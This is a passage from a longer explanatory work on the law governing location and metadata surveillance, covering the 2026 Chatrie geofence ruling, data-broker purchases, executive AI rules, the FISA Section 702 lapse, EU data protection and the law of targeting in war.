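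In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect people's bank records or the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company and take the risk that the company will pass it on. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, left almost all metadata without Fourth Amendment protection, since a company almost always holds it.

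The Court made an exception for phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's cell tower records without a warrant. It held that getting seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned partly that following someone for weeks used to be so expensive that police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording all their movements. The Court left open whether police could get records for a shorter period without a warrant, and whether they could request records for every phone in an area.

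In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that police conducted a search when they obtained users' location data from Google. Police were investigating a credit union robbery. Google gave them location data without names for 19 users, then fuller data for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that Google's Location History was more precise than cell tower records, let police reconstruct anyone's past movements with almost no effort, and was a kind of private journal that users consulted themselves.

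The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that a two-hour limit does little to restrain police who can pick any two hours from a complete record. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If six hours of data didn't count as a search, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home would "probably" be a search even for two hours, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search can't depend on what the police find.

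The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. But Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" without the service, and didn't tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Kagan added that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, so a rule that removed protection from anyone who opted in would protect very little.

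Justice Samuel Alito raised the hardest objection in his dissent. Police still need no warrant for bank records, even though card payments can also show which clinic someone visited and which causes they support, and people can hardly live without them. The majority answered that location records reveal far more, which is less convincing for someone who pays for everything by card. Alito also thought the Court shouldn't have taken a case about a method that Google's move to on-device storage had already made obsolete. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result, but because he thought the data was Chatrie's property, since Chatrie could edit, export and delete it.

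The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the federal appeals court in Virginia. A warrant for data on everyone near a building starts without a suspect, and this one let officers choose whose data to examine more closely. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. She noted that the officers first asked for the fuller data and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even among the nine users left on the list, three people's data showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital. In 2024, another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had already described geofence warrants as general warrants that the Constitution always forbids.

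Chatrie will probably remain convicted whatever the lower court decides. When police violate the Fourth Amendment, prosecutors usually can't use the evidence, but there is an exception for officers who relied on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will apply here. The Fifth Circuit also applied it, so court rulings against the police have not yet changed the outcome for the defendants.

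The ruling matters more for future requests to other companies. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them. Police now normally need a warrant to get those locations.

### What the ruling leaves out

*Chatrie* protects locations, but *Smith* still applies to the numbers a phone has called. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets police get those numbers with a subpoena, without a judge's approval.

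| What the police want | What they need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers a phone called, with times and durations | Subpoena | *Smith* and the 1986 statute |
| The towers a phone used | Warrant | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* |
| Location history held by an app company | Warrant | *Chatrie* |
| Every phone near a crime scene | Warrant, if a valid one is possible | Question sent back in *Chatrie* |
| Location data from a willing broker | Money, according to the agencies | No clear court ruling |

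Records of a person's contacts are therefore the easiest to get. Police looking for the director of Tomas's shipping company could use subpoenas to list the people she calls, and then the people they call. The police would need a warrant only to find out where one of those phones had been.

Even that protection does little for people police find through someone else. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and Alito's dissent cites a 1978 case for the rule that defendants can't rely on violations of someone else's rights. If police got Tomas's location data illegally and followed it to the director, she probably couldn't have the evidence against her thrown out, because the police had searched his records, not hers. Tomas could object, but unless prosecutors charged him too, he would have little reason to go to court. This gap is older than AI, but it becomes more important if AI makes it easy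 to examine 50 contacts instead of one suspect.

### Buying instead of compelling

Federal agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies only when the government forces a company to hand over records. Brokers sell their data willingly, and others can buy the same data. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so it does not prevent brokers from collecting location data.

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, who compares police buying data from brokers without a warrant to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key and walking into a tenant's home. The comparison is vivid but inexact, because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, while a broker usually has the records and often may legally sell them.

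Resch argues that *Chatrie* makes the agencies' position harder to defend. The Court refused to treat data as public just because a technology company held it, or to exempt short periods. If police need a warrant for two hours of someone's movements, it is odd that they can buy a year's worth of movements without one. The purchased data can be just as precise, and few people who let a weather app see their location understand that the police might end up with it.

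Parts of the opinion also support the argument that police can buy location data without a warrant. Kagan wrote that police intrude when they "demand" location records, and a purchase is not a demand. She stressed that people use their Location History as a journal, but they don't use a data broker's files that way. Gorsuch's property argument would also be weaker if an app's terms allowed the company to sell the data. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that the Court didn't say when people have "truly shared" information or what kind of consent is enough.

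On balance, the reasoning of *Chatrie* supports requiring a warrant for purchases, because the Court was worried about the government's ability to look back at anyone's movements, which is the same however it gets the data. But someone has to bring a case, and defendants can challenge bought data only if they learn that police used it. The lack of court records on Tangles suggests they rarely find out.

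Congress could settle the matter without waiting for a court. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up. A later bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, includes a similar restriction and hasn't passed either. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its own police from buying data to get around a warrant, but its law doesn't bind the FBI or ICE.

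### Rules for intelligence agencies

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* cover how the government gets data. Neither ruling deals with what an agency may do with data it already holds, such as asking a language model to rank everyone in it. For intelligence agencies, limits on such use come mostly from the executive branch's own rules.

In 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a policy framework on commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" datasets, meaning those that contain a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a "de minimis" volume of data about activities that establish a pattern of life. The possible protections include restricting access, requiring written justification and deleting Americans' information. Just Security criticizes the framework for not naming location data as sensitive and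 for letting each agency decide what counts as "substantial" and which protections to apply. The framework also covers only intelligence agencies, which excludes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, both of which bought phone location data.

President Joe Biden's 2024 national security memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Just Security considered it an important step but said it relied too much on agencies to police themselves. On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to speed up their use of AI.

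The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires their use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, so if buying a year of someone's movements is lawful, the clause doesn't stop an agency from analyzing them with AI. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the language on civil liberties "lip service".

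Officials had 90 days, until September 3, to set out the details in a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. They also had to issue an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex, which outsiders would not be able to read. The memorandum asks the officials writing the policy to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for AI elsewhere in government. To add a real limit, the policy would have to go beyond the June wording, for example by listing location data or requiring agencies to log searches for people.

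Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a statute, so in principle it is a firmer limit. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The government targets hundreds of thousands of people a year this way, and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results, according to Michigan Public (2026). The collection also picks up Americans' communications with the targets.

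Section 702 lapsed at midnight on June 12, 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008. Lawmakers had kept it alive since April with short extensions while they argued about warrants and data purchases. Civil-liberties groups wanted any renewal to also close the data-broker loophole. According to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), Republican leaders wouldn't allow votes on meaningful reforms, and the House then rejected another extension.

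The lapse didn't stop the surveillance. A special court had approved the program for another year in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that existing orders remain in force, under the court's oversight, until they expire. Collection can therefore continue until about March 2027 without a new law. The deadline was the reformers' main source of leverage, but it gave them less than it seemed to because collection can go on for about nine months after it.

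### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also set limits in its contract. Anthropic's Claude was running on the military's classified systems under a pilot contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defense contracting, and Anthropic sued.

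The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters and courts for how the military behaves. A commander may also need to know that a tool will work in a crisis without the manufacturer's permission. The June memorandum turns this argument into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

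The Pentagon's other argument, that existing law prohibits mass surveillance of Americans, is weaker because the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of commercial data as surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. So "any lawful use" and Anthropic's limit probably differ considerably on the purchase of location data.

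Contracts are a fragile protection. OpenAI, one of the companies that signed with the Pentagon, says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the value of that promise depends on how the term is defined. A supplier may also have trouble finding out what analysts do with its model on a classified network. An agency that found every supplier's terms too strict could run an open-weight model without a supplier.

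### Who may sell location data

Restrictions on selling data can protect information that limits on police don't cover. In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined the largest US carriers a total of nearly $200 million for selling access to customers' locations without their consent. The carriers sold the access to middlemen, who resold it, and a Missouri sheriff used one such service to locate people's phones without legal authority.

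The carriers appealed, arguing that the FCC couldn't impose such fines without a jury trial, and two appeals courts disagreed with a third over whether the carriers were right. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, eight years after the press exposed the sales. The case concerned the FCC's procedure, so its outcome couldn't make the sales legal. But such a long delay makes the fines a weak deterrent to companies that want to sell location data.

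The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees app data through its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it issued its first order banning a broker from selling sensitive location data, against X-Mode and its successor Outlogic. Later orders bar Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla from selling data about visits to places such as clinics, churches and military bases. Mobilewalla also may not keep data from advertising auctions for any purpose other than bidding in them.

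These FTC orders bind only the companies named in them. The order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel also has an exception for national security and law enforcement, so Venntel, which supplies the government, can in limited circumstances still sell agencies data that it can't sell to advertisers. Maryland and Oregon have gone further by banning the sale of precise location data. Their bans apply to every broker the laws cover, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that a particular company behaved unfairly.

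A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits Americans and American companies from selling bulk sensitive data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to buyers linked to them. For precise location data, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 American devices within a year, but there is no minimum for locations at certain listed government sites. Brokers that sell to foreign buyers elsewhere must forbid resale to those countries in the contract. Violating the rule can lead to prison.

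This rule fits the threat best, since it covers exactly the data that Central Command is worried about, but it is easy to get around. A front company in a third country can sign the contract and resell the data anyway. If a foreign broker gets the data directly from advertising auctions, there may be no American seller to punish. Central Command's reports of adversaries exploiting such data came to light a year after the rule took effect, but they don't prove that it failed, because some of the data may be older than the rule.

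### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, prohibits processing personal data without a legal basis, such as consent. Its definition of personal data explicitly includes location data and online identifiers. The law still covers records in which codes replace names if someone could reasonably work out whose they are, and studies of re-identification suggest that this is possible for most detailed location trails. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

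Regulators have enforced the GDPR much less strictly than its text allows, and ad exchanges still broadcast Europeans' data all day. One of the few large penalties directly about the trade in personal data came in 2021, when Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) for sharing users' locations and advertising IDs with advertisers without valid consent.

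The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter with governments. An EU directive once required phone companies to keep everyone's call and location records for six months to two years. The court struck it down in 2014, and in 2016 it ruled that member states couldn't impose such blanket retention in their own laws. It allows narrower measures, such as retaining records from particular areas or quickly freezing particular people's data. In 2022 it rejected a German law that required carriers to keep location data for just four weeks.

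This goes further than American law because it governs whether the records exist at all. Neither a court order nor an intruder can get last year's call log from a company that has deleted it, which protects Tomas as well as the director. But the court made an exception that lets a country facing a serious and genuine threat to national security order general retention for a limited time. France has used the exception to order a year's retention, and has renewed the order every year since 2021. Because a government can renew such an order indefinitely, the result can be close to the general retention that the court rejected.

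Other EU laws also have exceptions for national security. The GDPR doesn't cover the work of member states' own security services, which is outside the scope of EU law, so when a Hungarian security service buys Webloc, the strongest EU rules apply to the seller. The EU's AI Act bans software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them, which would cover a program that flagged people as likely smugglers from their movements alone. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A spy agency might therefore be able to run SKYNET on European phones legally, though a police force could not.

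The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from EU law, covers security services. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorized it. The court also said that metadata needs safeguards, as the content of messages does. But it did not forbid bulk collection, and it typically rules years after the surveillance.

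### Choosing whom to attack

In war, the law on who may be attacked matters more than these privacy rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out three duties that apply to a list of targets made from metadata. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. They must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. They must also do everything feasible to verify a target, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong.

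The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but customary law still requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions to spare civilians. The protocol also requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt, a rule the United States long disputed was part of customary law. In 2023 the Pentagon changed its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

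Metadata is poor evidence of what someone does, which is what matters most in law. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people whose continuous role in an armed group is to fight can also be targets, but that the group's financiers, recruiters and propagandists remain civilians. A phone that calls a commander every morning could belong to a deputy, a cousin or a driver. A driver who took the commander to and from home would normally still be a civilian, though an attacker could lawfully strike the car with the commander in it if the expected harm to civilians wasn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

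The Iranian guards who belonged to the armed forces were lawful targets once there was a war, and so was Ali Khamenei as commander-in-chief, whether or not starting the war was legal. Tracking the guards' phones raised no problem under the law of targeting. The killing of civilian nuclear scientists is much harder to justify, since designing a weapon isn't generally regarded as taking part in combat.

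No treaty sets the level of doubt at which an attack becomes illegal. At 10% precision, which SKYNET might have reached if there were 1,000 real couriers, attacking anyone on the basis of the score alone would clearly be illegal. Lavender's reported precision of 90% is harder to judge, because some soldiers on a battlefield act on worse information. But those soldiers usually have seconds to decide and may be under fire, while an analyst has time to check, and someone asleep at home normally poses no immediate threat.

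The duty to verify could therefore matter more than the program's accuracy. If 3,700 of Lavender's 37,000 names were wrong, and a careful check caught 80% of the wrong names while mistakenly removing 5% of the right ones, 740 wrong names would remain among about 32,400, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2.3%. The 20-second check that officers described could hardly achieve that. If their account is accurate, the army does not seem to have done everything feasible, especially as it had measured the error rate itself. Its own directives require verification, so it formally accepts the duty.

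Enforcement is weakest here. The law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, and armies keep that information secret. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to prove intent, which is difficult when an officer believed a list that was mostly right. The Pentagon directive that Trump ordered officials to update won't help much, because it covers weapons that select and strike targets themselves, not software that gives a person a list of names.

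### What reaches a foreign spy service

Almost none of these rules binds a foreign intelligence agency. The Fourth Amendment restricts American governments. The GDPR restricts the companies that a spy service buys from or hacks. The European Convention on Human Rights restricts only its member countries, and Russia left it in 2022. International law has no general ban on espionage. Hacking a phone company is a crime in nearly every country, but the hackers usually work from a country that won't extradite them. Italy convicted CIA officers over the Milan abduction, but the convictions mainly restricted where those officers could safely travel.

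The remaining rules apply to companies that spy services go through to get data. The Justice Department's rule makes it riskier for an American broker to sell data to Iran. In April 2025 the British regulator Ofcom banned operators from leasing out the network addresses that surveillance companies use to send SS7 location requests, and gave them a year to end most existing leases. A company that had leased a British address would have to find one in another country, but Iran doesn't need to lease one if it sends requests through an Iranian operator.
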